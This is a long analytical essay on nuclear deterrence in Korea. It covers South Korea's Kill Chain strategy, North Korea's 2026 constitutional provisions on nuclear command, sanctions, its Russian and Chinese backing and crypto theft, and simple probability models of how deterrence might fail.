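South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own and plans to counter the North's with conventional ones. Bowers and Hiim, two Scandinavian-based defence scholars, describe the plans in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. The defence ministry announced two parts of the strategy in 2012 and added another in September 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test:

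- **Korea Air and Missile Defence** would shoot down missiles after launch.
- **Kill Chain** would detect that the North was about to fire and destroy its missiles, launchers and control centres first.
- **Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation** would answer a North Korean attack by hitting the country's leaders and military headquarters.

President Moon Jae-in dropped the last two names while negotiating with the North, but spending on the weapons rose from 1.17 trillion won (about $1 billion) in 2014 to 6.16 trillion won (about $5 billion) in 2020. Bowers and Hiim see the programme partly as insurance against abandonment by the United States. South Korea would have its own deterrent straight away, and some of its missiles could later carry nuclear warheads if it decided to build them.

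South Korea probably could not disarm the North in this way. Bowers and Hiim estimate that its 59 F-15K fighters could launch 86 long-range cruise missiles in a first strike, if 73% of the aircraft were ready and each carried two. South Korea also had 60 ground launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles. According to a 2016 South Korean news report, the goal was to destroy 70% of the North's long-range artillery and missiles within 24 hours. That would be a great success against conventional forces, but against nuclear forces it would leave 30% of the missiles and most of a day in which to fire them. The air force would have to protect Seoul from artillery at the same time.

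The odds have since worsened. In August 2024 North Korea held a ceremony for the delivery of 250 new launchers to front-line units. Bowers and Hiim wrote in *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (2024) that South Korea might have to hit hundreds or even thousands of targets in a very short time. The North can add launchers much more cheaply than the South can find and destroy them.

### How fear could start a war

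Kill Chain depends on recognizing that North Korea is about to fire, but the clearest warning signs are steps that North Korea would also take if it feared an attack. Suppose Seoul thinks there is a 10% chance that Kim is about to attack, and then sees his missile launchers leave their bases. He would certainly move them before an attack. If there were only a 10% chance that he would move them without planning to attack, the sighting should raise Seoul's estimate to about 53%. In a crisis, though, Kim would want to hide his launchers from Kill Chain. If that made the chance of his moving them without planning to attack 80%, the sighting should raise the estimate only to about 12%.

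The warning is therefore least informative when South Korea most needs it. A president who gave it the same weight as a warning in a quiet month could order an unnecessary strike, with little time to find the mistake. A missile fired from 500 kilometres away lands in about six minutes, so a government that wants to destroy it before launch has to decide on incomplete evidence.

Kim would have the same problem, with worse information. If he saw South Korean aircraft loading missiles, submarines leaving port and American bombers arriving, he would have to judge whether they were responding to his own launchers moving or preparing to strike. If he thought a strike was coming, the 2022 law would allow him to fire first. Each government could then take the other's precautions as proof that its fears were justified.

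This can happen even if neither side wants a war, provided each believes that the other may be about to strike and that going first would be less bad than going second. North Korea has spoken openly of striking before an enemy can launch a pre-emptive attack, and Jun warns that the two countries' doctrines could lead to this outcome.

### Do the plans deter or destabilize?

Bowers and Hiim think South Korea's strategy may make Kim less willing to threaten nuclear war in peacetime but more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. He would fear losing his weapons, and an attack on them would hit so many targets that he could easily mistake it for an attempt to overthrow him. Threatening him personally adds to the danger because a leader in hiding may avoid telephones and radios that could reveal his location, which would make a ceasefire harder to arrange, and a leader who expects to die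 has little reason to want one.

Lee and Ham (2021), both South Korean officers who had worked on deterrence policy, disagree in *South Korea's Conventional Forces Buildup*. They argue that Seoul would not launch a pre-emptive strike without consulting Washington, because a democracy with an open economy would suffer almost unimaginable losses if the North retaliated. They also think that South Korea's conventional forces help deter small attacks. Kim might doubt that the United States would risk nuclear war over such an attack, but he would have less reason to doubt that South Korea would respond with its own missiles.

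Ellsberg's critical risk, (N − F) / (N − B), helps show where the two pairs disagree. Suppose that before South Korea has either plan, Kim values no war (N) at 60, striking first (F) at 20 and being struck first (B) at 10. The threat of retaliation against leaders makes striking first worse for Kim, so F falls to 10. Kill Chain makes being struck first worse because he would lose more of his weapons, so B falls to 0.

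| South Korean plan | F | B | Kim does better to strike first if he thinks an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 10 | more than 80% likely |
| Retaliation against leaders | 10 | 10 | never |
| Kill Chain | 20 | 0 | more than 67% likely |
| Both | 10 | 0 | more than 83% likely |

With these invented figures, the two plans together make Kim slightly more cautious, which supports Lee and Ham. But Kill Chain also changes how likely he thinks an attack is. If it raises his estimate in a crisis from 70% to 85%, he will strike first even though the threshold for doing so has risen. Lee and Ham's reassurance that Seoul would hardly ever pre-empt helps only if Kim believes it, and if he does, Kill Chain deters him much less.

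Others have tried to keep the benefits and reduce the danger. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, suggested in 2025 that the allies rely on denial in all but the most serious crises, partly to ease North Korea's fears for its survival. *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) argues for conventional counterforce by comparing it with reliance on American nuclear weapons, which carries risks of escalation and entrapment. That comparison is fair, since an American nuclear threat could also frighten Kim into firing early.

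In their 2024 essay, Bowers and Hiim concede that South Korea's missiles would be valuable in a conventional war and could limit the damage in a nuclear one. They call the automatic strike in the 2022 law "an entirely predictable response" to threats against North Korean leaders. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, as is Lee Sang-kyu's view that the clause was a reply to the retaliation plan. But North Korea has not explained its reasons, and it has feared American strikes for much longer than South Korean ones.

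The threat of retaliation against leaders seems more useful than the threat of pre-emption. Kim can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but he cannot be sure of avoiding a pre-emptive strike, because South Korea might misjudge what he is about to do. Lee and Ham are more convincing when they say that Seoul should not give up its missiles for nothing. They would rather trade the missiles for cuts in the North's nuclear weapons or army, though North Korea has shown no interest in such a deal.

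### The "nuclear trigger" and Article 89

In September 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution, DW reported. Two changes in 2026 dealt with how Kim would control those forces in a war.

The ruling party's congress of February 2026 endorsed a command system that state media call Haekpangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The Ninth WPK Congress* (2026) describes it as an integrated system meant to ensure automated and prompt nuclear responses. "Automated" could mean that computers pass Kim's orders quickly to missile crews, or that missiles would launch without any order from him. North Korea has not published enough for outsiders to tell which. However, state media reported that KN-25 units fired under the system in a drill in April 2024, which suggests that it transmits orders and co-ordinates salvoes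 rather than launching missiles without orders.

The South Korean government made the text of North Korea's revised constitution public in May 2026. 38 North's *Quick Take* interprets it as combining amendments from several sessions of the assembly between 2021 and March 2026. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. As translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the article also lets him hand decisions on nuclear use to a "state nuclear command body". Delegating launch authority means letting subordinates order nuclear use under stated conditions, but Article 89 states none and does not mention Kim's death or an attack on him.

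Many news reports nevertheless said that North Korea had just changed its rules to require nuclear retaliation if Kim died. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* described a constitutional revision that guaranteed it, and IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* presented the wording about an automatic strike as newly revised. Both quoted Article 3 of the nuclear law, whose wording dates from 2022. The constitution does not order automatic retaliation. Its Article 89 allows Kim to delegate the decision, whereas the 2022 clause requires a strike once an attack has endangered the command system.

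Analysts also disagree about whether the delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. 38 North thinks it highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, because North Korea had most likely planned for years to delegate launch authority in a war and had put this into the 2022 law.

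That depends on how one reads the automatic clause. Lee Sang-kyu wrote in 2022 that treating it as delegation would go too far. He compared it to Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in case an American attack destroyed its leadership. Perimeter could launch a rocket that flew over the country and sent firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. North Korea probably lacks the sensors and communications for such a system, but Lee thought it would try to build one over the long term. North Korea could carry out the clause much more simply with a sealed order telling missile crews what to do if they lost contact with Pyongyang.

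The Institute for the Study of War is right that the public wording is new, and 38 North is probably right about the planning, because any army that expects heavy bombing needs a plan for losing its headquarters. But nobody outside North Korea has seen the plan, so Article 89 is better evidence of what Kim wants his enemies to believe than of what his officers are authorized to do.

Kim gave up little power by publishing the revised constitution. The body that could receive launch authority appears to be part of the command structure under his own commission, and Article 89 does not mention officers in the field. According to 38 North, the assembly can no longer remove him from office. Article 90 also lets him dismiss the premier and the head of the assembly's presidium between sessions.

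### Weapons that always fire and never fire

A nuclear state wants its weapons to always fire when the leader orders it and never to fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Keeping warheads in a guarded store, away from their missiles, makes it harder for a rogue officer to use one, but an enemy may bomb the store or the road out of it. Giving crews complete missiles and the codes to fire them solves that problem, but a crew could then start a nuclear war by mistake if its radio failed.

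A small calculation shows what Kim gains and risks by delegating. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of killing him or cutting him off before he can order retaliation. Suppose each commander he authorizes has a 50% chance of being alive, able and willing to fire after such an attack, and a 1% chance of firing by mistake or without good reason in a crisis. If the commanders' chances are independent, the results are as follows.

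| Commanders authorized | Chance of retaliation after a decapitation strike | Chance of a mistaken or rogue launch in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | over 99% | 10% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for many other figures. The first few commanders provide most of the extra deterrence, and each one after that adds nearly as much risk as the last but very little deterrence. This favors delegating to a small group, as Article 89 allows. Delegation works much less well if the group is in one bunker, because a single bomb could kill all of them. Kim would need to put them in different places, with separate ways of reaching the missile units.

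New weapons may lead Kim to delegate more authority to fire. Mansourov expected that missile submarine captains and mobile launcher commanders would need this authority in a crisis because they would probably be out of contact. Bowers and Hiim make a similar point about submarines. They think North Korea favours tight central control in peacetime, but they do not know what it would do in a crisis, and its technical safeguards against unauthorized launch are probably rudimentary.

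One-man rule makes the choice harder. If an attack killed an American president, everyone in the chain of command would know that the vice president was now in charge. North Korea has published no comparable line of succession. South Korean intelligence has suggested that Kim's daughter now has the standing of an heir, but the Swedish Institute of International Affairs notes that other analysts doubt it, and she is probably still too young to join the party. After a strike on Pyongyang, several people might claim to be in charge, and missile officers would have to decide whom to obey. An enemy therefore has more to gain from killing Kim than from killing most other leaders, and Kim has a greater need for someone who can act without him.

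Kim also has more reason to distrust any officer he allows to fire a nuclear weapon without asking him first. That officer would be powerful in peacetime too, and could be valuable to anyone planning a coup. Kim could limit this danger by waiting to delegate until war looks close, but he would then be relaxing control just when mistakes are most likely. A surprise attack might also kill him before he had delegated.

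A North Korean commander who had lost contact with Pyongyang could not easily tell whether Kim was dead or a cable had failed. If his orders said to fire, he might fear execution for hesitating. He might also decide that Kim could no longer punish him and that surrender offered the best chance of saving his family. Kim needs officers who would avenge his death but would never turn the weapons against him while he was alive, and he can't test in advance whether they would avenge him.

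### What Iran and Venezuela probably taught Pyongyang

American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and the war that killed Khamenei began in late February. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces*, published in March, found no public comment from Pyongyang on what it was learning from Iran. Accounts of what North Korea learned are therefore mostly inferred from its situation and earlier behaviour.

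The timing of North Korea's decisions also leaves unclear whether it was reacting to Maduro's capture or Khamenei's death. The automatic strike had been law since 2022. The party must have prepared its endorsement of the nuclear trigger before the Iran war began, though perhaps after Maduro's capture. On 23 March Kim told the assembly that North Korea would permanently strengthen its nuclear forces, but in 2022 he had already called its nuclear status irreversible. If the assembly adopted Article 89 at that March session, it did so after Khamenei's death and may have been responding to it, but it may equally have been publishing an older plan.

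Iran had the means to move towards a bomb but had not built one, and the United States and Israel attacked it in June 2025 and again in 2026. The lesson analysts mention most is that nuclear weapons protect their owner. Kim almost certainly noticed, and the comparison with Iran gives him another reason to keep his arsenal, but it does not prove that the arsenal has kept him safe. 38 North points out that North Korea deterred an American attack in 1994 with its artillery near Seoul, and Iran had no equivalent.

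The two cases also make the danger to Kim look more real. 38 North thinks North Korea had probably begun improving its leaders' protection and its plans for fighting without headquarters after earlier Israeli strikes on leaders in the Middle East and the raid on Venezuela. This inference is reasonable, since any ruler in Kim's position would check his own security. Maduro's capture complicates plans to retaliate after a leader's death, because a captured leader is still alive and his enemies can use him as a hostage. The 2022 clause might apply to a capture, since it covers any attack that endangers nuclear command, but it is unclear whether officers would fire at the people holding Kim.

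Iran's government survived Khamenei's death and kept fighting. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* attributes this partly to mosaic defence, a doctrine that gives regional commanders authority in wartime. Iran also had strong institutions apart from the supreme leader, above all the Revolutionary Guards. Benjamin Young, who wrote the analysis, thinks North Korea has nothing similar, because political and military power there comes from Kim alone. He warns that the war may lead Kim to lower his threshold for nuclear use.

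Young's evidence supports two responses. Kim could copy Iran and give his commanders more authority, so that killing him would not stop the war. Or he could plan to fire sooner, before anyone could kill him. Iran's experience would encourage a ruler who cared mainly about his state, but delegation did not save Khamenei. For a ruler who cares mainly about his own life, delegation helps only if it persuades his enemies not to attack. This is one reason for Kim to publicize Article 89 whether or not he intends to use it.

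The lesson from recent US attacks that could cause the allies the most trouble is that a military build-up can precede a strike. The United States spent about a month moving ships and aircraft to the Middle East before it attacked Iran in 2026, and it also built up forces before the June 2025 strikes and the raid on Venezuela. According to 38 North, Pyongyang probably expects a similar build-up before any large attack on North Korea and may be tempted to act before it is complete. North Korea was already calling allied exercises rehearsals for invasion, so this would strengthen an old suspicion. In a future crisis, Washington might send bombers and an aircraft carrier to discourage Kim from attacking, and he could mistake them for preparations to attack him.

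## Sanctions, Russia and China: what North Korea now has to lose

If Kim Jong Un attacked first, he would risk his country's trade, aid and alliances as well as his life. He has more trade and support to lose than he did in 2018, when UN sanctions had wiped out nine-tenths of North Korea's export earnings. Since then, Russia has bought its shells and used its soldiers, China has welcomed Kim back, and his hackers have stolen billions of dollars. Many writers treat the loss of trade and support as negligible because the country is so isolated, which was a good argument in 2018 but is weaker now. Russia and China could do most to cut off that trade and support, but they now punish very little of what he does.

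### What the sanctions cut off

From 2006 to 2016, the UN Security Council aimed its sanctions mainly at North Korea's weapons programmes and its elite. It then extended them to the whole economy.

| Year | What prompted the Security Council | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First nuclear test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, luxury goods |
| 2009 | Second nuclear test | All North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts to report violations |
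| 2013 | Satellite launch and third nuclear test | Bulk cash and banking that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2016 | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests | Limits on coal and iron exports; inspection of all cargo |
| 2017 | Long-range missile tests and sixth nuclear test | All exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles; refined oil imports above 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad, who had to go home by the end of 2019 |

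KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, estimates the North's trade from what its partners report. The figures leave out trade with South Korea and secret arms sales.

| Year | Exports | Imports | China's share of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion | over 90% |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.6 billion | 96% |
| 2021 | $0.08 billion | $0.6 billion | 96% |
| 2024 | $0.36 billion | $2.3 billion | 98% |

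North Korea's exports fell by about 91% in two years, which probably helps explain why Kim asked for sanctions relief in Hanoi in 2019. The loss came too late to stop the weapons programme, since he had already tested his largest bomb and three intercontinental missiles by the end of 2017.

Kim caused the next collapse in trade himself when he closed the borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. By 2021 total trade had fallen 78% from its 2019 level, a steeper drop than the sanctions had caused. He had public health reasons for the closure, since North Korean hospitals could not have coped with a large outbreak. But the decision also shows that he will give up most of his country's trade when he sees a danger at home, so the threat of losing trade is weak.

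### Shells, soldiers and a treaty

North Korea began arming Russia in late 2022, and large shipments of shells followed in 2023. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, later set up a team to monitor the sanctions. The team reported in 2025 that North Korea had sent up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles since the trade began. About 11,000 North Korean troops went to Russia's Kursk region in late 2024 to fight a Ukrainian incursion, and more than 3,000 others followed early in 2025. South Korean intelligence later estimated that about 2,000 of the troops had been killed.

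In return Russia has sent air defence equipment and, according to the same team, more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, over twice the UN limit. The Atlantic Council's *North Korea may be the biggest winner of Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) also counts combat experience among the gains. *Previously Unseen Sums*, from the Ukrainian business site Ekonomichna Pravda, reports a Bloomberg estimate that North Korea earned up to $22 billion in foreign currency from the war between 2022 and 2025. That averages up to $5.5 billion a year, almost twice the country's earnings from all recorded exports in 2016.

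The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that North Korea's economy grew by 3.1% in 2023, 3.7% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025. Lim Soo-ho, a researcher at an institute linked to South Korea's intelligence service, calls this a "temporary war windfall" (Park, 2026, *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says*). Lim finds that most of the growth was in heavy industry and construction, that ordinary people gained little, and that growth could falter if Russia stopped ordering weapons.

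Russia has also protected North Korea at the United Nations. It voted for every sanctions resolution from 2006 to 2017, but in May 2022, after North Korea had resumed intercontinental missile tests, it joined China in vetoing a new one. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, while China abstained. The panel shut down at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force, but the team that now monitors them has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can each veto anything stronger.

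Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a defence treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024. Article 4 commits each country to help the other with all available means if a foreign state invades it and puts it in a state of war. The article does not cover a war that Kim starts, and it refers to each country's own laws, which leaves Moscow some room to decide how much help to give. But Kim has already interpreted it broadly. In April 2025 his government cited Article 4 to justify sending troops to Kursk, although Russia had started that war by invading Ukraine. In Korea, either side might strike because it thought the other was about to, and both could then claim to be the victim.

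Sung-Yoon Lee (2026), in *North Korea's military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine*, describes North Korea as Russia's reserve arsenal and potentially its reserve army. That gives Moscow a reason to keep the regime alive and to oppose a war in Korea, which would use up the shells Moscow wants to buy.

### The theft from Binance

On about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance thinks the attackers may have got in through an engineer's laptop. TRM Labs is a company that traces such thefts, and its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* found that most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

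TRM Labs attributes 100 crypto thefts since 2017 to North Korea, worth $12.8 billion. Of that, $7.4 billion was stolen in 2026, more than in the previous nine years combined. North Korea accounted for 85% of the value hackers stole from the crypto industry worldwide in the year to late October, up from 7% in 2020. The Binance theft alone accounts for most of this year's jump, so 2026 may be exceptional.

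North Korea also can't spend everything it steals. Digital currency issuers and the managers of one trading network froze nearly $2.7 billion of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance, about 42%. A US court then authorized the Justice Department to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). The thieves usually hand what is left to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Even so, North Korea may have kept more from theft in 2026 than it earned from legal exports in any year since the sanctions tightened. An FBI official says the regime relies on the money to fund its weapons.

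The freeze hurt the thieves more than any threat of punishment had, and it worked by denial, reducing what they gained from the theft. But TRM Labs estimates that they still hold $2.4 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

### Kim's price for talking to Trump

Kim's new income has made sanctions relief less valuable to him as an offer from Washington. In Hanoi he wanted relief from the sanctions that had cut his exports by about $2.6 billion a year. Russia alone may now pay him twice that. 38 North's *North Korea Briefing* (2026) notes that the party congress in February showed no sign of working towards sanctions relief and instead called for self-reliance and tighter discipline.

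That month Kim said that the two countries could coexist peacefully if the United States accepted his nuclear programme, and that otherwise they faced "eternal confrontation". *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's 'outreach'* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on American attempts to reach him. In 2025 Trump tried the existing telephone lines and other channels but got no answer. American officials then waited outside North Korea's UN mission in Manhattan and handed a letter to a passing diplomat. The diplomat later put it, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting.

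Before Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026, his officials discussed larger concessions. *Trump asked Kim Jong Un to meet* (Kim Hyo-jin 2026) lists a declaration ending the Korean War, liaison offices in the two capitals, and a statement that would neither recognize North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it disarm. In exchange, Kim Jong Un would limit nuclear and missile tests. Dropping the demand for disarmament is close to what Pauly recommends to make American assurances believable. The liaison offices have been on offer since 1994.

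Accounts of Kim's response differ. PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that he ignored the offer to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments explored a meeting, but it fell through because Kim set conditions that Washington would not accept. Nobody has published the conditions, but if the Journal's account is right, Kim is still bargaining. A Trump administration official denied any effort to explore a meeting, and the White House said its policy on denuclearization had not changed.

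His sister Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official, had left some room for that on 4 November. She called an end to America's hostile policy "a major premise and key to solving all problems", Xinhua's *DPRK says U.S. continues to send "hostile" signals* (2026) reported. She also said that talks were an option for peace but not necessary for her country's own interests, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026). She did not press for recognition as a nuclear power, as Kim Ye-seul (2026) noted in *Kim Yo Jong leaves out 'recognition' and brings up 'dialogue'*. Three weeks later her brother said that he was not seeking recognition from anyone.

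Kim may be reducing his demands, or he may think that Russia and China have already given him what he wanted from Washington. The second explanation is more likely, because he did not meet Trump even though the American proposals came close to his February terms. If Lim is right that the Russian money is temporary, Kim may become more willing to negotiate when it stops.

### China's support

Xi Jinping arrived in Pyongyang on 8 June 2026 for his first visit since 2019. It was also his first foreign trip of the year, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi lands in North Korea for rare visit* (2026). Xi told Kim that China would not waver in its support for him, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi vows unwavering support for North Korea's Kim* (2026). CBS News reported that Kim made his first state visit to China in late 2026. Press TV notes that Beijing now tends to call for a "fair and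 impartial" approach to the peninsula instead of publicly demanding denuclearization.

China still has more power over North Korea than Russia does. It handles almost all of the North's recorded trade, and its oil keeps the country running. But if China used that power and the regime fell, it could face refugees, a war on its border and American troops in the northern half of the peninsula. Kim knows this, so he is unlikely to believe a threat to cut him off completely, but China could much more credibly threaten to delay aid or refuse him a summit.

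China's 1961 defence treaty with North Korea is still in force. In August 2017, at the height of the Guam crisis, an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, said that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired missiles at American territory first, but should step in if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the regime. The editorial did not set policy, and Beijing could have disowned it later. But it was a well-designed warning, because it made Chinese protection depend on Kim not starting the war.

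### Do meetings with China reduce tests?

Yongjae Lee (2023), in *China's Diplomatic Leverage on North Korean Provocations*, tried to measure how much China restrains North Korea. For each of the 300 months from 1995 to 2019, he counted North Korea's missile and nuclear tests and its meetings with China at the level of foreign minister or above. He separated the meetings by whether both countries' leaders attended, only one did, or neither did. He also controlled for unrest in North Korea, sanctions, and threats from the United States and its allies.

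North Korea held an average of 1.67 tests in years with more than three high-level meetings with China, and 7.15 in years with three or fewer. All three kinds of meeting were associated with fewer missile tests in at least some of Lee's models, but only summits were associated with fewer nuclear tests. Meetings seemed to help more when sanctions were heavy or there was unrest at home, but they did not seem to help when the United States and its allies were threatening the North. If that is right, China has the least influence in a crisis, when it would matter most.

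Lee's results are less solid than they look because most of the gap in testing comes from one period, 2012 to 2017. Lee's averages imply 93 tests in the 13 years with few meetings and 20 in the other 12. But 74 of the tests took place in that one period, when there were only 1.5 meetings a year and no summits. If all six of those years belong in the group with few meetings, the other seven years in that group averaged 2.7 tests, not far above the average of 1.67 in the 12 years with more meetings. The period also differed in many other ways, including that North Korea had a new ruler who was racing to finish his missiles.

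China was also refusing to meet Kim partly because of his tests. In 2012 it told him he could visit only if he dropped plans for a third nuclear test. He refused and did not visit. The tests therefore helped cause the shortage of meetings, and Lee's method cannot separate that from any effect the meetings had on the tests. Looking at tests one or two months after a meeting helps a little, but not when both governments plan their diplomacy and missile launches many months ahead.

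Lee also misreads the size of the effects. He takes a coefficient of −0.64 to mean 0.64 fewer tests. But his models work with logarithms, so the expected number of tests is multiplied by

e^(−0.64) ≈ 0.53

which is a fall of about half. He likewise reads the coefficient for summits, −14.4, as 14.4 fewer tests, although North Korea averaged only about 0.4 tests a month. A number like that almost certainly means that no test happened in any month with a summit. One of his methods gives it a margin of error small enough to look conclusive, while the other gives a standard error of 646. Summits are rare and most months have no test anyway, so a clean record in those months proves little. The finding on nuclear tests is weaker still, because North Korea has held only six.

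Before his state visit in late 2026, Kim met Xi in Beijing in September 2025 and in Pyongyang in June 2026. North Korea fired ballistic missiles within two months of the first meeting and again in September 2026, but it has not tested a nuclear weapon in that time. Chinese support therefore does not seem to discourage missile launches, though it may still discourage nuclear tests, which Kim also has other reasons to avoid.

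The Russian alliance is too new for a study like Lee's, but Moscow's public actions look more like permission than restraint. It has vetoed sanctions, exceeded the oil limit and bought weapons that the Security Council forbids North Korea to sell. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korean denuclearization a "closed issue". Russian diplomats may be urging caution in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

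### More to lose or more protection?

Kim's alliances with Russia and China could make him take fewer risks, because he has more to lose, or more risks, because his allies protect him from punishment. Both can be true for different acts, because the benefits of an alliance restrain a ruler only from acts that would lead someone to take those benefits away.

Suppose his patrons' support is worth B to Kim, and an act would gain him g but carry a probability q that they withdraw the support. Leaving other costs aside, he holds back if

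qB > g

Suppose a nuclear test is worth 2 to Kim and carries a 20% chance of losing his patrons' support. If that support is worth 5, the expected loss is 1 and he tests, but if it is worth 20, the expected loss is 4 and he does not. Now suppose a theft is also worth 2, but his patrons care so little that the chance of losing their support is 1%. Even if that support is worth 20, the expected loss is 0.2, so he steals. Making Kim richer would not stop him from stealing unless China or Russia began to object.

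North Korea's record since 2022 favours the prediction that protection makes Kim bolder. It has sold arms on a large scale, although the Security Council has banned such sales since 2009. It has also sent troops to a foreign war and carried out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In 2022 it launched missiles at a record rate, after the Council had stopped agreeing on new penalties. But the alliance with Russia cannot explain all of this. Most of the 2022 launches came before the large arms deals, and the growth of the cryptocurrency industry gave thieves far more to steal.

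North Korea shows much less sign of boldness where its actions might lead to war. The database of provocations records no deaths in the South through early July 2026. In October North Korea accused the South of staging a mine explosion in the demilitarized zone, so at least that incident is disputed. But the quiet began after 2010, well before the alliance with Russia, so the alliance did not cause it, and the alliance may be too recent to have done harm.

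The Cold War is a longer test of whether patrons restrain Pyongyang, and it gives little reason to expect that they will. Kim Il Sung had defence treaties with both Moscow and Beijing when his commandos attacked the Blue House in 1968, and when his agents set off a bomb in Rangoon and blew up a South Korean airliner in the 1980s. Moscow and Beijing refused to back another invasion but did not stop these attacks. They have the same reason to oppose a major war today, and no obvious reason to care more about small attacks than they did then.

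### What isolation did not prevent

North Korea was close to its most isolated in February 2017, when its agents murdered Kim Jong Nam with a banned chemical weapon in a crowded Malaysian airport. The penalties were small for such a killing. Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador. Pyongyang then stopped nine Malaysians from leaving North Korea, and released them in exchange for the body and three men whom Malaysian police had wanted to question. That November, the United States returned North Korea to its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

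Isolation may have encouraged some of the crimes. A government that cannot legally sell coal has more reason to sell shells or steal cryptocurrency. The timing only partly supports this, since North Korean hackers robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, before the broadest sanctions. The regime also sold missiles and helped Syria build a reactor while it still had legal trade to lose. Whether or not the country is isolated, the regime seems to commit these acts because they bring in money and because nobody threatens Kim's life over them.

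North Korea's restraint over major war has not varied with its stake in the international order. It had Soviet subsidies in the 1980s, almost no help at the start of the famine, very little trade in 2021 and billions of dollars from Russia by 2025. In all that time it never invaded the South, and it has not used a nuclear weapon since it got one. A stake that has changed so much is unlikely to be the main cause of such steady restraint. The ruler's fear of losing his life and his power has been there throughout, and so has the strength of the forces facing him. That does not prove that they explain the restraint, but deterring nuclear use or a major war does not seem to depend on drawing North Korea into the world economy.

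Kim's new income could matter most to whether he sells nuclear material or technology. American officials thought North Korea helped Syria for cash. With billions coming in from Russia and from theft, Kim has less need to risk selling uranium. If Russia stopped buying and cryptocurrency exchanges improved their security, he would have the same reason to sell nuclear material as his father had, and far more of it to spare.

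## Estimates and war games about how deterrence could fail

North Korea has had nuclear weapons for just over twenty years and has never used one in war. The Korean peninsula has not had a major war in that time, so nobody knows how Kim Jong Un would behave in one. American intelligence analysts, war-gamers and scholars have tried to work it out from his interests, his weapons and his past conduct. They have learned a good deal about how deterrence could fail, but much less about how likely that is.

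### What twenty years without nuclear use can show

Suppose that the chance of North Korean nuclear use is the same every year, p, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without nuclear use is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 20 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |
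| 1% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 36% | 64% |
| 14% | 5% | 95% |

The last row is the 95% upper bound. If the yearly risk had been above about 14%, the chance of reaching 2026 without nuclear use would have been less than 5%. The absence of nuclear use is good evidence that neither Kim nor his father was eager to use the bomb, but much weaker evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1% or 5%. Someone who initially thought 1% and 5% equally likely should now give 1% a probability of about 70%.

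The calculation also gives every year equal weight, though in 2006 North Korea had only a half-kiloton device and no proven way to deliver it. Jackson writes in *Practical Policies to Prevent Nuclear Catastrophe* that the world came closer to nuclear war in 2017 and early 2018 than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Starting the count at the end of 2017, when Kim declared his nuclear force complete, leaves nine years and raises the upper bound on annual risk to about 28%. If nearly all the danger lies in crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. By the same test, four crises without nuclear use, counting those of 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2017, rule out only a risk above 53% per crisis.

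The years are not independent either, because two men made all the decisions and faced the same alliance throughout. If Kim is cautious, he has probably been cautious for all fifteen of his years in power, so those years are closer to one observation than to fifteen. An illness, a new ruler or a war over Taiwan could quickly change the conditions, making the past a poor guide.

The record without a major war is longer, at 73 years since the armistice, which puts the upper bound on the yearly chance of one at about 4%. If Kim would use nuclear weapons only in a major war, the same limit applies to nuclear use. But North Korea had not tested a bomb for most of those years, so the limit holds today only if acquiring the bomb did not change what has prevented war.

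The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that estimating the probability of specific events can still help governments manage escalation. For Korea, it helps to estimate separately how likely a war is and how likely Kim would be to use nuclear weapons once it had begun.

### What American intelligence agencies expect
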